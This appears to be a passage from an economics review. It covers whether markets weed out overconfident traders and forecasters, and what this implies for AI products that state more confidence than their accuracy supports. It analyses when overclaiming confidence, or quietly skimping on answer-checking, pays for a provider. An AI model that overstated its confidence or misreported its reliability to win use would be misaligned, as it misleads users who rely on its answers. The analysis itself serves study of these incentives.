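Suppose both bettors in the even-money example have a relative risk aversion of 2, which makes them more cautious than the logarithmic bettors, whose risk aversion is 1. By Blume and Easley's formulas for this case, a bettor who correctly believes that yes has a 70% chance puts only 60.4% of his stake on yes and the rest on no as insurance. Wealth grows fastest with a 70 to 30 split. An equally cautious bettor who believes the chance is 84.5% chooses that split, because his overconfidence offsets his caution.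 If both save the same fraction of their wealth, the overconfident bettor's wealth grows about 2% faster per bet.

Sandroni lets the traders decide how much to save, and the result changes. Suppose both have a discount factor of 0.9, so they value consumption in the next period at 90% of consumption now. The accurate bettor then saves 92.9% of his wealth each period. The overconfident one saves only 88.1%, because he expects his winnings to provide for him. Saving less costs him about 5% of his wealth per bet, which is more than he gains by betting more boldly. Sandroni shows more generally that, among traders who have the same discount factor and choose their own saving, those who predict accurately end up the most prosperous.

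Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to any allocation in which nobody could gain without somebody else losing. They found that survival depends only on traders' discount factors and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. A trader's survival index is the logarithm of his discount factor minus the relative entropy of his beliefs, and anyone whose index is below the highest vanishes.

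Greater patience can therefore make up for less accurate beliefs. The bettor who believes 72% would beat an accurate rival with a discount factor of 0.95 if his own were 0.951. The bettor who believes 90% would need a much larger advantage. If his discount factor were 0.95, he would win only if the accurate bettor's were below about 0.81. When errors are small, the market may select more for patience than for accuracy.

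Sandroni's result also depends on how traders' preferences tie saving to risk. In standard models, one number governs both a trader's dislike of risk and his reluctance to shift consumption between periods. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture on a 2020 paper by Borovička, explains that separating the two allows traders with distorted beliefs to survive and even dominate. According to Majumdar's *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (2026), this can happen when risk aversion exceeds the inverse of the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (a trader's willingness to move consumption between periods).

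In the even-money example, an elasticity of 1 would make both bettors save the same fraction whatever returns they expected. The cost of saving too little would disappear, and the overconfident bettor would have his 2% advantage back. (Borovička's traders face market prices and not a bookmaker's fixed odds, so the example shows only one part of the mechanism.)

In *Survival in Speculative Markets*, Dindo (2019) analyses survival in terms of "effective" beliefs and discount factors, meaning those implied by a trader's consumption decisions. A trader's wealth depends on their actions, and a cautious trader who thinks an event is 84.5% likely can act just like a bolder one who thinks it is 70% likely.

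### When accurate traders can't take the other side

Sandroni, like Blume and Easley, assumes complete markets, in which traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible outcome. If some claims can't be traded, an accurate trader may have no way to profit from someone else's mistake.

Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset that always doubles the money invested in it. One buyer knows this, and another is certain that it triples the money. The optimist saves more to buy more of the asset, and the accurate buyer has no contract for betting against him. The accurate buyer starts with half of their combined wealth and has 40% after one period and less than 2% after ten. Optimism makes this buyer save more, but it made the bettor in the earlier example save less, because the two differ in how willing they are to postpone consumption.

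Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, and they don't claim that inaccurate traders always win when markets are incomplete. Their encyclopedia entry, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), cites Sandroni's observation that accurate traders with logarithmic utility are favoured even in incomplete markets. Nobody seems to have a general rule for which missing contracts allow which errors to persist.

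### When total wealth keeps growing

The 2006 result also requires the economy's total resources to stay within fixed bounds. If they grow forever, risk aversion matters again, because it also determines how strongly a trader prefers to consume now when he expects to be richer later. For example, if total resources grow by 2% a period, Blume and Easley's modified index implies that a trader with logarithmic utility who believes a probability is 78% when it is actually 70% displaces an equally patient, accurate trader whose risk aversion is 2. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, similarly found that even slight differences in preferences can allow an investor with persistently and substantially wrong beliefs to dominate.

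*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) models traders who have identical preferences and consume only at the end, so the overconfident can't ruin themselves by saving too little. An optimist then outlasts a rational trader if the optimist's error is not too large. In one illustration, the "moderately optimistic" survivor expects growth of about 25% when the true rate is 12%. Optimists with much larger errors die out, and so do pessimists.

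*Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) allows consumption along the way and gives all traders the same utility function. Accurate traders win if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded. Outside those cases, the outcome depends on whether risk aversion grows fast enough compared with forecast errors. Very risk-averse traders keep their consumption from diverging much even when their beliefs do, so an inaccurate trader can keep a substantial share. The paper calls the standard assumption of constant relative risk aversion a knife-edge case, because the result can fail for utility functions arbitrarily close to it.

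### How long elimination takes

Yan modeled a market in which some investors misjudge the economy's average growth rate. With realistic numbers, he found that selection was "excessively slow", even where accurate traders must win eventually.

Majumdar gives a formula that shows how slowly an inaccurate trader can lose ground. If a trader's forecast of growth is wrong by *e* a year, growth has volatility *σ*, and both traders have relative risk aversion *γ*, the logarithm of his consumption relative to a rational trader's falls by *e*²/(2*γσ*²) a year on average. With an error of one percentage point, a risk aversion of 1 and a volatility of 15%, which Kogan and colleagues use in several illustrations, the trader's relative consumption takes about 310 years to halve. With a volatility of only 3%, it would take about 12 years. The decline is slower at higher volatility because a noisier year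 of growth penalises a bad forecast less.

In Majumdar's model, a trader's squared errors add up, so being too optimistic in one decade doesn't offset being too pessimistic in the next. His share of consumption shrinks to zero if the total grows without limit, but he keeps some share if he improves quickly enough for the total to stay finite. An AI product that was badly overconfident at launch could therefore survive this kind of selection by becoming calibrated soon afterwards.

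*What Can Rational Investors Do About Excessive Volatility and Sentiment Fluctuations?* (Dumas, Kurshev and Uppal, 2005) studies an error closer to overconfidence as finance usually defines it. One group of investors trusts a worthless public signal and becomes more optimistic or pessimistic with each new reading. Rational investors eventually take this group's money, but only after a very long time. They can't simply bet that prices will return to a sensible level, because the overconfident group may become even more extreme first, so they protect themselves by holding fewer shares and more bonds. A few rational investors do little to calm the market, because volatility falls only in rough proportion to their share of the market.

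### Influence after the money has gone

Friedman's argument assumes that traders stop affecting prices once they have lost their money. Kogan and colleagues show that a trader with very little wealth can still move prices. In their simplest example, a share pays a dividend between 0 and 1, and its price is 0.50, measured in safe bonds that pay 1. A new trader then buys the right to nearly all of the dividend if it is below 0.01, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. This costs him less than 0.01, yet the share's price falls to about 0.25. Everyone else would have almost nothing to live on if the dividend were that low, so the bond becomes much more valuable to them relative to the share, because it would still pay 1.

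A pessimist can have this effect without intending to. In another of their illustrations, a pessimist's share of wealth falls from 50% to 1% by the middle of a 50-period economy, but he still distorts the prices of claims on very bad outcomes. Kogan and colleagues later adopted a stricter definition of influence, under which inaccurate traders lose their long-run effect on prices if relative risk aversion is bounded. They note that some long-lived assets may remain mispriced even then.

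### What has to carry over to AI products

A bettor who loses has less to stake next time, but a provider that charges a flat fee does not automatically lose money when its AI product is wrong. The result carries over only if an AI product gains or loses resources according to its errors once outcomes are known, and loses more for a confident error than for a hesitant one.

In the pool, the accurate bettor also collects what the overconfident one loses. A calibrated provider can't bet against a rival's answers, so it is in much the same position as the accurate buyer in the one-asset example. It gains from the rival's mistakes only if disappointed customers switch to it.

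The number of settled outcomes available depends on whose records are used. A large provider may answer millions of questions a day, so pooled records could quickly reveal even a two-point exaggeration. A single buyer who checks ten answers a month would need almost six years to accumulate 700 settled outcomes, even if every answer could be checked immediately.

Unlike the bettors, firms can also raise money from investors. Blume and Easley distinguish between firms that grow from retained earnings and firms that raise capital. Losses shrink the first kind directly. The second kind can continue if investors overestimate its prospects, as long as those investors still have money to put in. An overconfident provider funded this way could lose money on its errors for years and still expand.

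## Models of firms that sell answers and do not bear the losses

Unlike a bettor, a firm that sells answers is hurt by a mistake only if it later loses customers or a prize, or has to pay damages. Economists studied how this affects the honesty of professional forecasters long before AI products existed, and some recent models treat AI firms as the sellers. The models reach different conclusions about whether sellers exaggerate, mostly because they make different assumptions about what buyers can see and when.

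### Competing for first place

A forecaster paid according to her Brier score does best by reporting the probabilities she believes, but this changes if she is also rewarded for beating a rival. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about both their score and their rank, and found that these forecasters typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe.

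Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and another who thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she believes she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 91% instead, she wins whenever the event does happen, so she believes her chance is 80%. The exaggeration lowers her expected score by only 0.012, on a scale where a perfect forecast earns 1. A bonus for winning worth about 2% of a perfect score is therefore enough to make her exaggerate.

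*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests in which all forecasters have the same information and the closest forecast takes the prize. It proves that, with enough rivals, every forecaster in equilibrium reports either 0% or 100%. Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event is 70% likely. In equilibrium, seven of them say 100%, three say 0%, and each can expect a tenth of the prize. Anyone who switched to an honest 70% would never win, because somebody at one of the extremes would always be closer. The ten forecasts average 70%, although none of them is calibrated.

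Some contestants do play this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions. He modelled his competitors' likely entries as well as the games, and searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

This kind of gambling works badly when there are many independent questions. Suppose the two earlier products, which are both right 70% of the time but state 90% and 70% confidence, give the same answers. The product that states 90% gets the better Brier score only if more than 80% of the answers turn out to be right. Its chance of scoring better is 70% on a single question, 15% on ten questions (with a 23% chance of a tie), and about 1% on 100. A provider therefore has little to gain from this gamble if buyers score thousands of its answers.

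But a thousand questions may contain far fewer than a thousand independent outcomes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that an AI forecaster could bet confidently on one underlying event, such as which party wins an election, and answer all related questions accordingly, so its answers would tend to be right or wrong together. It was unclear whether models at the time did this, because their forecasts weren't very consistent with one another.

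Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without randomness can make honest reporting strictly the best strategy. Buyers who all choose the top-ranked product are applying such a rule. Witkowski and colleagues instead propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises with her own score and falls with the average score of her rivals. In the earlier example, the forecaster who believes 80% would put her chance of winning at 50.5% if she reports honestly and 49.9% if she reports 91%. Honesty improves her chances, but the lottery is so close to a coin toss that it does little to identify the better forecaster. It does much better over many independent events, when each event has its own lottery and the prize goes to whoever wins the most lotteries.

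A buyer who expects exaggeration can correct for it. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who knows how the forecasters exaggerate can infer what they actually believe and remain well calibrated, while one who takes the forecasts at face value will be overconfident.

### Protecting a reputation

Rewards for seeming well informed can have the opposite effect. Suppose the public expects the economy to grow by 2%, and an analyst's private research, taken alone, points to 4%. If the two sources are equally reliable, her best estimate is 3%.

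In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) assume that the market judges a forecaster's research by inferring from her forecast what the research showed, then comparing that with actual growth. Suppose growth was expected to be 2% before she did her research, and the research points to 4%. She gives the two equal weight and expects 3%. If she forecasts 3% and the market assumes she is honest, it will infer that her research pointed to 4%. Since she expects growth of 3%, she would look better informed if the market thought her research had pointed to 3%, so she forecasts 2.5%.

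A market that understands this will stop taking her forecasts at face value, so her wish to look like a good forecaster makes her forecasts less informative. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no equilibrium reveals all of her information. In the one they work out, she can convey only whether her research points above or below the public expectation.

In a contest with a very large number of such analysts, she exaggerates. A forecast of 3% is the most likely to be right, but she would share the prize with fewer rivals the further actual growth is from 2%. The table applies Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas to the example, assuming a standard error of one percentage point for both the public expectation and the research.

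| What the analyst's reward depends on | Her forecast |
|---|---|
| The size of her error | 3.00% |
| Reputation, when the market takes her to be honest | 2.50% |
| Reputation, when the market knows better | 2.56%, whatever figure above 2% her research gives |
| Coming first among very many rivals | 3.24% |

Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, combine the contest and reputation motives in one model. Forecasters exaggerate if the contest matters more and shade towards the public expectation if reputation does. They are honest only if the two motives happen to cancel out exactly, which in the paper's example occurs when reputation has 20% of the weight. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment on the reputation game, found widespread misreporting even where honesty could have been an equilibrium, so people may be less honest than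 the theory allows.

A cautious forecaster in these models stays close to what everybody already believes, but does not necessarily express doubt. An AI product that repeated a popular misconception with complete certainty would count as cautious while being overconfident. It therefore does not follow from these models that providers who care about their reputations will avoid selling overconfident products.

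The result also assumes that the forecaster knows no more about her own ability than the market does. Ottaviani and Sørensen explain that forecasters who know their ability well enough tend to exaggerate instead. Better-informed people have more reason to depart from the consensus, so forecasters can show talent by making bold forecasts. AI providers are probably closer to this second kind of forecaster, because they test their models extensively before selling them and most buyers don't.

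Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that forecasters do best by reporting honestly if the market commits in advance to judging them only by the size of their errors. For AI products, this would require buyers to record the product's answers and how sure it seemed, then compare them with what happened.

### Paying a reseller to check

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a market in which AI agents buy answers from the companies that run large models and resell them to users. Each reseller picks a model and a price and then decides, out of the user's sight, how much effort to put into checking. The symbols are:

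- *x*: checking effort, which costs the reseller *c*(*x*)
- *h*₀ and *h*(*x*): the chance of a hallucination without checking and with effort *x*, where *h*(*x*) = *h*₀ exp(−*βx*) and *β* measures how well checking works
- *p* and *k*: the price the user pays and the fee the reseller pays for the model
- *δ*: the value today of a dollar earned in the next period
- *V*: the present value of keeping the customer

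A user who receives a hallucination leaves for good. The reseller therefore checks only if

*c*(*x*) ≤ *δ* × [*h*₀ − *h*(*x*)] × *V*, where *V* = [*p* − *k* − *c*(*x*)] / [1 − *δ*(1 − *h*(*x*))].

The left side is the cost of checking today, and the right side is the amount by which checking reduces the chance of losing the customer, multiplied by the customer's value from the next period on. If the future has no value (*δ* = 0), the right side is zero and resellers put no effort into checking. They then compete only on which model they use, and charge exactly what that model costs them.

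When resellers care about the future, competition pushes the price down to the lowest level at which checking answers is still worthwhile for them. That price includes a profit, because a reseller that earned nothing from its customers would have no reason to fear losing them. Stronger price competition would therefore make the answers worse in this model.

Iyidogan and Ozkes divide users into error-tolerant and error-averse, and find that effort rises with the share who are error-averse. In their numerical example, an error-tolerant user gains 1 from a right answer and loses 1.5 from a hallucination, while an error-averse user gains 3 and loses 10. Checking costs *x*²/8, *β* is 0.7 and *δ* is 0.95. A cheap model costs 0.05 per answer and hallucinates 20% of the time. The table, calculated from their formulas, shows what happens if this model is the only one for sale.

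| Share of error-averse users | Effort | Hallucination rate | Price | Reseller's profit per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.9 | 10.7% | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 26% | 1.4 | 7.4% | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 65% | 1.97 | 5.0% | 0.87 | 0.33 |

Effort stops rising at about 1.97 because everyone buys under the same contract. (Iyidogan and Ozkes put the hallucination rate at that level below 2%, but their formula gives 5%.) At a price of 0.87, error-tolerant users gain almost nothing from the service, and any further checking would drive them away. A lawyer who shares a product with people who use it for fun therefore can't get more checking than those people are willing to pay for.

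The example also includes a better model, which costs 0.30 and hallucinates 13% of the time. Resellers switch to it once error-averse users make up about 26% of the market. Effort then drops to about 1.0, because the better model needs less checking, and the hallucination rate falls from 7.4% to 6.6%.

The effort condition compares only full effort with none, but a reseller could also make a partial effort. In the 26% row, a reseller that quietly halved its effort would earn more than with either full effort or none. If resellers can do this, careful checking requires a higher price than the model implies.

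The users are also unusually well informed, because they recognise every hallucination as soon as they receive it. If they noticed only half of them, or noticed them two years late, the threat of leaving would have much less effect on the firm. On the other hand, the model leaves out the damage that public criticism can do, because departing users warn nobody and uninformed newcomers replace them.

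The model omits stated confidence and liability. The reseller can check an answer, but it can't sell a doubtful one with a warning, and it never pays damages. The model is therefore about carelessness, and it is relevant to overconfidence only because users receive checked and unchecked answers in the same form.

### Where in the supply chain the losses fall

In Iyidogan and Ozkes's model, the company that runs the underlying AI model makes no decisions. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) lets both that kind of company and several competing firms that are its customers invest in making the AI safer. The customers could be, for example, travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors like this, but not catastrophes.

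The customer firms bear the cost of accidents. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes them invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. In an example worked from Tsoy's formulas, two similar firms each earn 0.040. If one cuts its cost per unit from 0.5 to 0.4 by reducing accidents, its profit before paying for the investment rises by 0.024 to 0.064. Its rival's profit falls to 0.035, so the industry as a whole gains only 0.019.

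The upstream company may invest too little in safety. In the basic model it faces no liability or reputational damage, so it benefits from safety only through the access fees its customers agree to pay. Because the company and its customers bargain over those fees, they share the value that its investment creates. Minimum safety standards raise investment, but very strict ones reduce profits and might drive the company out of the market.

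This could matter for calibration because the AI developer, which is best placed to fix an overconfident AI model, has the weaker incentive in Tsoy's model. A travel agency can add warnings to its chatbot's answers, but it may be unable to do much if the underlying AI assigns high probability to false answers.

### What buyers would pay for calibration

In all of these models, the seller weighs honesty against something else it wants. Buyers might also pay for calibrated products. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* calculates what calibration is worth to buyers when an AI product is reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others that look similar.

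The calculation depends on a reliability ratio, which is the error a buyer can tolerate divided by the product's average error. Error here means the expected squared error on a task. At a ratio of 1, a buyer who can't tell good answers from bad ones breaks even by relying on all of them. With a perfectly calibrated product, the buyer can see how uncertain each answer is and ignore the ones that aren't worth using. The table gives the average payoff per task from the model's formulas, where a perfect answer is worth 1 and not using the product is worth 0.

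| Reliability ratio | Payoff from relying on every answer | Payoff with perfect calibration | Share of tasks on which a calibrated buyer relies on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 | 35% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 88% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 96% |

The gap between the two payoffs shrinks as reliability rises. But a buyer who would lose money by relying on every answer can decline to use the product, so at a ratio of 0.5 calibration is worth 0.18 to him rather than 1.18. Compared with the buyer's best alternative, calibration is worth most at a ratio of 1, where it adds 0.34. At a ratio of 3 it adds only 0.01, so buyers would pay very little for it.

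Calibration can reduce revenue for a provider that charges per answer, as the last column shows. Without calibration, buyers never use the product when the ratio is below 1 and always use it when the ratio is above 1, so calibration creates sales for a weak product and reduces them for a good one. At a ratio of 2, the provider would sell 12% fewer answers. It might recover the lost revenue by raising its price, since buyers are slightly better off with calibration. A flat subscription would avoid the loss.

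The ratio also depends on how much error the buyer can tolerate, so the same product has a lower ratio for a hospital than for someone planning a holiday. As models improve, demand for calibration should fade first among casual users. Buyers with more at stake may only be starting to use the products by then, and would still value calibration highly.

### When biased products compete

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) presents the most optimistic of these models. It shows that a user who consults several AI products, each of which serves its provider's interests more than hers, can still do almost as well as she would with a product that served only her.

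The main condition is that the providers' biases roughly cancel, meaning that some weighted average of their interests matches the user's interests to within a small error, *ε*. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults several medical AIs, each sponsored by a different drug company. Each AI is biased towards its sponsor's drugs, but these biases cancel when averaged across the AIs.

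If one provider switched to behaving like a perfectly aligned product, the user could ignore the others and get the best possible result. In equilibrium, no provider gains by making this switch. Because the providers' average interest is nearly the same as the user's, she wouldn't gain much from it either, so she must already be within 2*ε* of the best result.

This version assumes that an aligned product could teach the user which action is best for her. It also assumes that she knows how each product behaves and that she responds optimally. In another version, she evaluates all the products and uses only the best one. That version doesn't need the first assumption, but she must be able to work out how well each product would serve her on average, which a buyer who learns about errors two years late can't do.

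Overconfidence may also be a bias that providers share, so averaging wouldn't cancel it. The drug companies want the doctor to choose different drugs, but providers that charge per answer would all like users to act on their answers. Suppose each provider shares the user's interests except that it gains an extra amount *b* whenever she acts on an answer. Every weighted average of the providers' interests then contains the same *b*, so *ε* can't be smaller than *b*/2. The theorem guarantees only that she loses no more than *b*, the full bias.

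Collina and colleagues tested the cancelling condition by writing 100 variations of a prompt and using a language model to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under each. The best weighted mixture of the results matched the target much better than any single variation. They found the same with film ratings and opinion polls. But variations on one prompt differ more or less at random, so averaging them should help. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about biases that firms share because they make money in the same way.

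### When overclaiming pays

None of these models combines stated confidence with delayed discovery and liability. The following inequality does so in a very simple way. It is an original illustration and not a result from any of the papers. Overclaiming pays if

*G* > *e* × *a* × *δ*ᵀ × (*R* + *L*),

where:

- *G* is the extra margin that the provider earns now by overclaiming
- *e* is the extra error rate that the buyer suffers as a result
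- *a* is the chance that the buyer traces an error to the product
- *δ* is the monthly discount factor, and *T* is the feedback delay in months
- *R* is the future margin that the provider loses when an error is traced
- *L* is what it then has to pay in liability

Suppose *G* = 2, *e* = 0.1, *a* = 0.5, *δ* = 0.98 and *R* = 50.

| Feedback delay | Liability | Expected loss from overclaiming | Better policy when *G* = 2 |
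|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.50 | Honesty |
| 24 months | 0 | 1.54 | Overclaiming |
| 24 months | 20 | 2.16 | Honesty |

With no liability, overclaiming becomes more profitable than honesty once the delay exceeds about 11 months. At 24 months, a liability of about 15 is enough to reverse this. The actual size of the liability depends on the law and on what the provider's contracts exclude.

These results depend heavily on the discount rate. At 2% a month, a dollar due in two years is worth 62 cents today. That discount is steep for an established company but might be reasonable for a start-up that could close before then. At 0.5% a month, the expected loss after 24 months is 2.22 even without liability, and honesty is still more profitable. For a patient firm, delay probably does more harm by making errors harder to trace than by reducing the present value of losses. If the chance of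 tracing errors also falls from 50% to 40%, the expected loss drops to 1.77 and overclaiming is again more profitable.

The inequality treats *G* as fixed, but *G* depends on what buyers believe and what rivals do. If buyers know that every product exaggerates by 20 points and adjust for it, as Lichtendahl and Winkler's decision maker does, a provider that overclaims by the usual amount deceives nobody. But if a provider honestly states 70%, buyers will take that to mean 50%. *G* is then the business that the provider loses by being honest, and it could still be large.

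## Laboratory markets with human advisers and traders

Whether overclaiming is profitable depends partly on how much extra business a seller gains by sounding certain. Psychologists have tested this in experiments where people buy or follow advice from advisers who differ in how confident they seem. People usually prefer the more confident advisers when they can't see the advisers' mistakes, but often lose that preference when they can.

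### Selling guesses about weight

*Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011) reports experiments in which some participants sold advice to others, who earned money by correctly guessing people's weights from photographs. *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) explains that advisers stated their guesses by spreading 100% over a set of weight ranges. A cautious adviser might put 70% on 170–179 pounds and 15% on each neighbouring range, while a bolder one might put all 100% on 170–179. Before choosing an adviser, buyers saw the percentages but not the weight ranges they referred to, so they had to rely on the advisers' confidence and whatever they remembered from earlier rounds.

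In the competitive version, buyers chose among four advisers in each of eight rounds, according to a New Scientist report reposted in Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. The more confident advisers sold more from the start. Advisers concentrated their percentages further as the game went on, although Ariely notes that they didn't become more accurate. In a second study, each buyer faced a single adviser and decided only whether to buy. Those advisers were also overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell, but it didn't escalate. In a third study, Radzevick and Moore found that competition drove overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others.

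A lone adviser only has to seem worth paying, but an adviser competing with three others has to seem better than all of them. When one adviser claims more certainty, the rest are therefore under pressure to do the same. Kyle and Wang's commitment effect can't explain why overconfidence was profitable in this market, because it depends on rivals holding back, and here they became bolder.

In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confident advisers more than outweighed this. One likely reason is that avoiding advisers who make mistakes punishes inaccuracy, not exaggeration. Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time, but one claims 90% and the other 70%. A buyer picks whoever was right in the last round, and picks the more confident one if both were right or both were wrong. Those ties occur 58% of the time, so the exaggerator makes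 79% of the sales. To punish overconfidence itself, the buyer would have to penalize confident mistakes more than hesitant ones.

Moore told New Scientist that following the most confident person often makes sense, because precision and expertise tend to go together. For example, people give narrower ranges on subjects they know well. But sellers can also give narrow ranges without that knowledge.

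### Mistakes that the audience can see

People do sometimes hold confident mistakes against the person who made them. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney and colleagues asked college students to evaluate testimony. In one experiment, described in The Psychologist, the students at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. The students then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which had nothing to do with the accident, and now found the unconfident witness more credible.

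MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses. Whom they believed depended on whether a witness had good grounds for being as sure as he was, not on confidence or accuracy alone. This is close to the penalty that was missing from the weight-guessing market.

The penalty also has to last. In the earlier example, suppose the buyer sees everyone's results and prefers the exaggerator except after his mistakes. If she avoids him for one round after each mistake, she still buys from him 70% of the time. This falls to 49% if she avoids him for two rounds, and to 17% if she avoids him for five.

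Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, brought the two lines of research together by using the weight-guessing task with fictional advisers whose confidence and accuracy they could set separately. In their first study, 184 participants, mostly students, looked at ten photographs. For each one, a participant made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. Confident advisers were on average 95% sure of their answer and hesitant ones 30% sure. During the first five photographs, an adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight after each one. At the end they rated their adviser on a five-point scale:

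| | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised the rating of an accurate adviser by a little over 0.4 standard deviations and lowered the rating of an inaccurate one by about 0.8. Accuracy had a larger effect, about 1.8 standard deviations. These effect sizes, like those below, are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming equal group sizes.

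Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, but the adviser's confidence made no significant difference, even when the adviser was always wrong. Participants thought less of the overconfident adviser but did not discount his advice significantly more than that of an equally inaccurate, hesitant one. If buyers of AI products behave the same way, a product could get bad reviews for overconfidence without being used much less.

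These were extreme cases. An adviser who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row is easy to catch, but a product with 90% stated confidence and 70% accuracy is not. It will get at least four of its first five answers right 53% of the time, and that record looks much like what a user would expect at 90% accuracy.

### When checking costs something

In their second study, Sah and colleagues varied how 377 participants could find out whether the advice was right. One group learned this for free after each of five photographs, and another never learned it. A third group could give up one lottery ticket to find out, when they could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows how far participants moved towards the advice.

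| Feedback on accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Costs one ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Confidence had a clear effect on behaviour only when feedback was missing or expensive. Sah and colleagues tested each condition separately, so differences between rows are less certain than differences within a row.

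Participants who had to pay for feedback bought it only 22% of the time. Confident advice also discouraged them from checking. Those with a hesitant adviser bought feedback for an average of 1.58 photographs out of five, and those with a confident adviser for only 0.63. This can be rational, since someone who believes an adviser is 95% likely to be right has little reason to pay for confirmation. But it also makes them less likely to discover that an adviser is exaggerating.

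The experiment suggests that overclaiming can lower *a*, the chance that a buyer traces an error to the product. The inequality for when overclaiming pays treats *a* as unaffected by what the provider says. In the earlier example with no feedback delay and no liability, overclaiming brought the provider 2 and cost it 2.50. If overclaiming also reduced *a* in the same proportion as feedback purchases fell in the experiment, from 50% to about 20%, it would cost only 1.00 and would pay even without a feedback delay.

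Participants rated confident, accurate advisers as more credible when they could see the advisers' record (4.41) than when they could not (3.54), but the advisers were about equally persuasive either way (0.84 with the record and 0.89 without it). Participants who could not see the record expressed reservations about confident advisers but mostly followed their recommendations. A provider that wants to be trusted therefore has a reason to publish its error rate, but one that only wants customers to use its answers may not.

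### Why visible mistakes don't always help

In an earlier set of experiments by Price and Stone, students compared fictional financial advisers who judged the chances that 24 fictional stocks would rise. Two thirds preferred to hire the overconfident adviser, even though they saw the outcomes (Wake Forest University, 2001).

Sah and colleagues suggest several explanations. Price and Stone's participants did not make their own forecasts or, apparently, earn money for choosing well, so they had less reason to pay attention. The overconfident adviser exaggerated by only 15 percentage points, which may have been too little to notice. Both advisers also always favored the same outcome, and in the 18 of 24 cases where they were right, the bolder forecast was closer to the truth.

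Suppose, to simplify, that the honest adviser always said 75% and the other always said 90%. A student who compared them one stock at a time would see the exaggerator do better 18 times and worse six times. But the honest adviser has the better Brier score (0.19 against 0.21, where lower is better), because the exaggerator's losses on those six stocks outweigh the gains on the other 18. To prefer the honest adviser, a buyer must therefore see the outcomes and also give extra weight to large errors, which most people probably don't do when they compare forecasts informally.

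Participants' tasks also differed between experiments. Radzevick and Moore's buyers chose among rival advisers, whereas Sah and colleagues assigned each participant one adviser and did not allow switching. Sah and colleagues therefore measured trust and influence, which affect sales, but not sales themselves. None of these experiments combined rival sellers with a clear record of how often each seller's stated confidence had been justified. An AI market with published calibration scores would have both, so the results don't settle how buyers would behave in it.

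### Figures, ranges and manner

Expressing uncertainty hurts advisers less in some forms than in others. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran 12 studies in which 17,615 people predicted sports results, other people's survey answers or deaths from COVID-19, with rewards for accuracy. Participants then saw an adviser's best guess, either alone or with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true value. In all but one of the studies, people were at least slightly more likely to follow the advice when it came with an interval.

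The apparent conflict with the weight-guessing market may arise because the participants faced a different choice. Radzevick and Moore's buyers compared several advisers' percentages side by side, so a cautious adviser looked worse than a bold one. Gaertig and Simmons's participants compared an adviser's guess with their own. They may have taken a range as a sign that the adviser had thought about what could go wrong, and no bolder competitor made the range look weak.

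Advisers also convey confidence through their manner. *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality* reports an experiment in which courtroom experts were rated most credible when they showed moderate confidence. If the same holds for chatbots, one that sounds absolutely certain might do worse than one that sounds fairly sure. The weight-guessing market shows no such drop at the highest confidence, perhaps because 100% next to 70% looks like a better offer rather than arrogance. Sah and colleagues cite earlier work by Van Swol and Sniezek, which found that written statements of confidence affected people most, even when they met the adviser in person.

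### Advisers who raise their confidence to win a client

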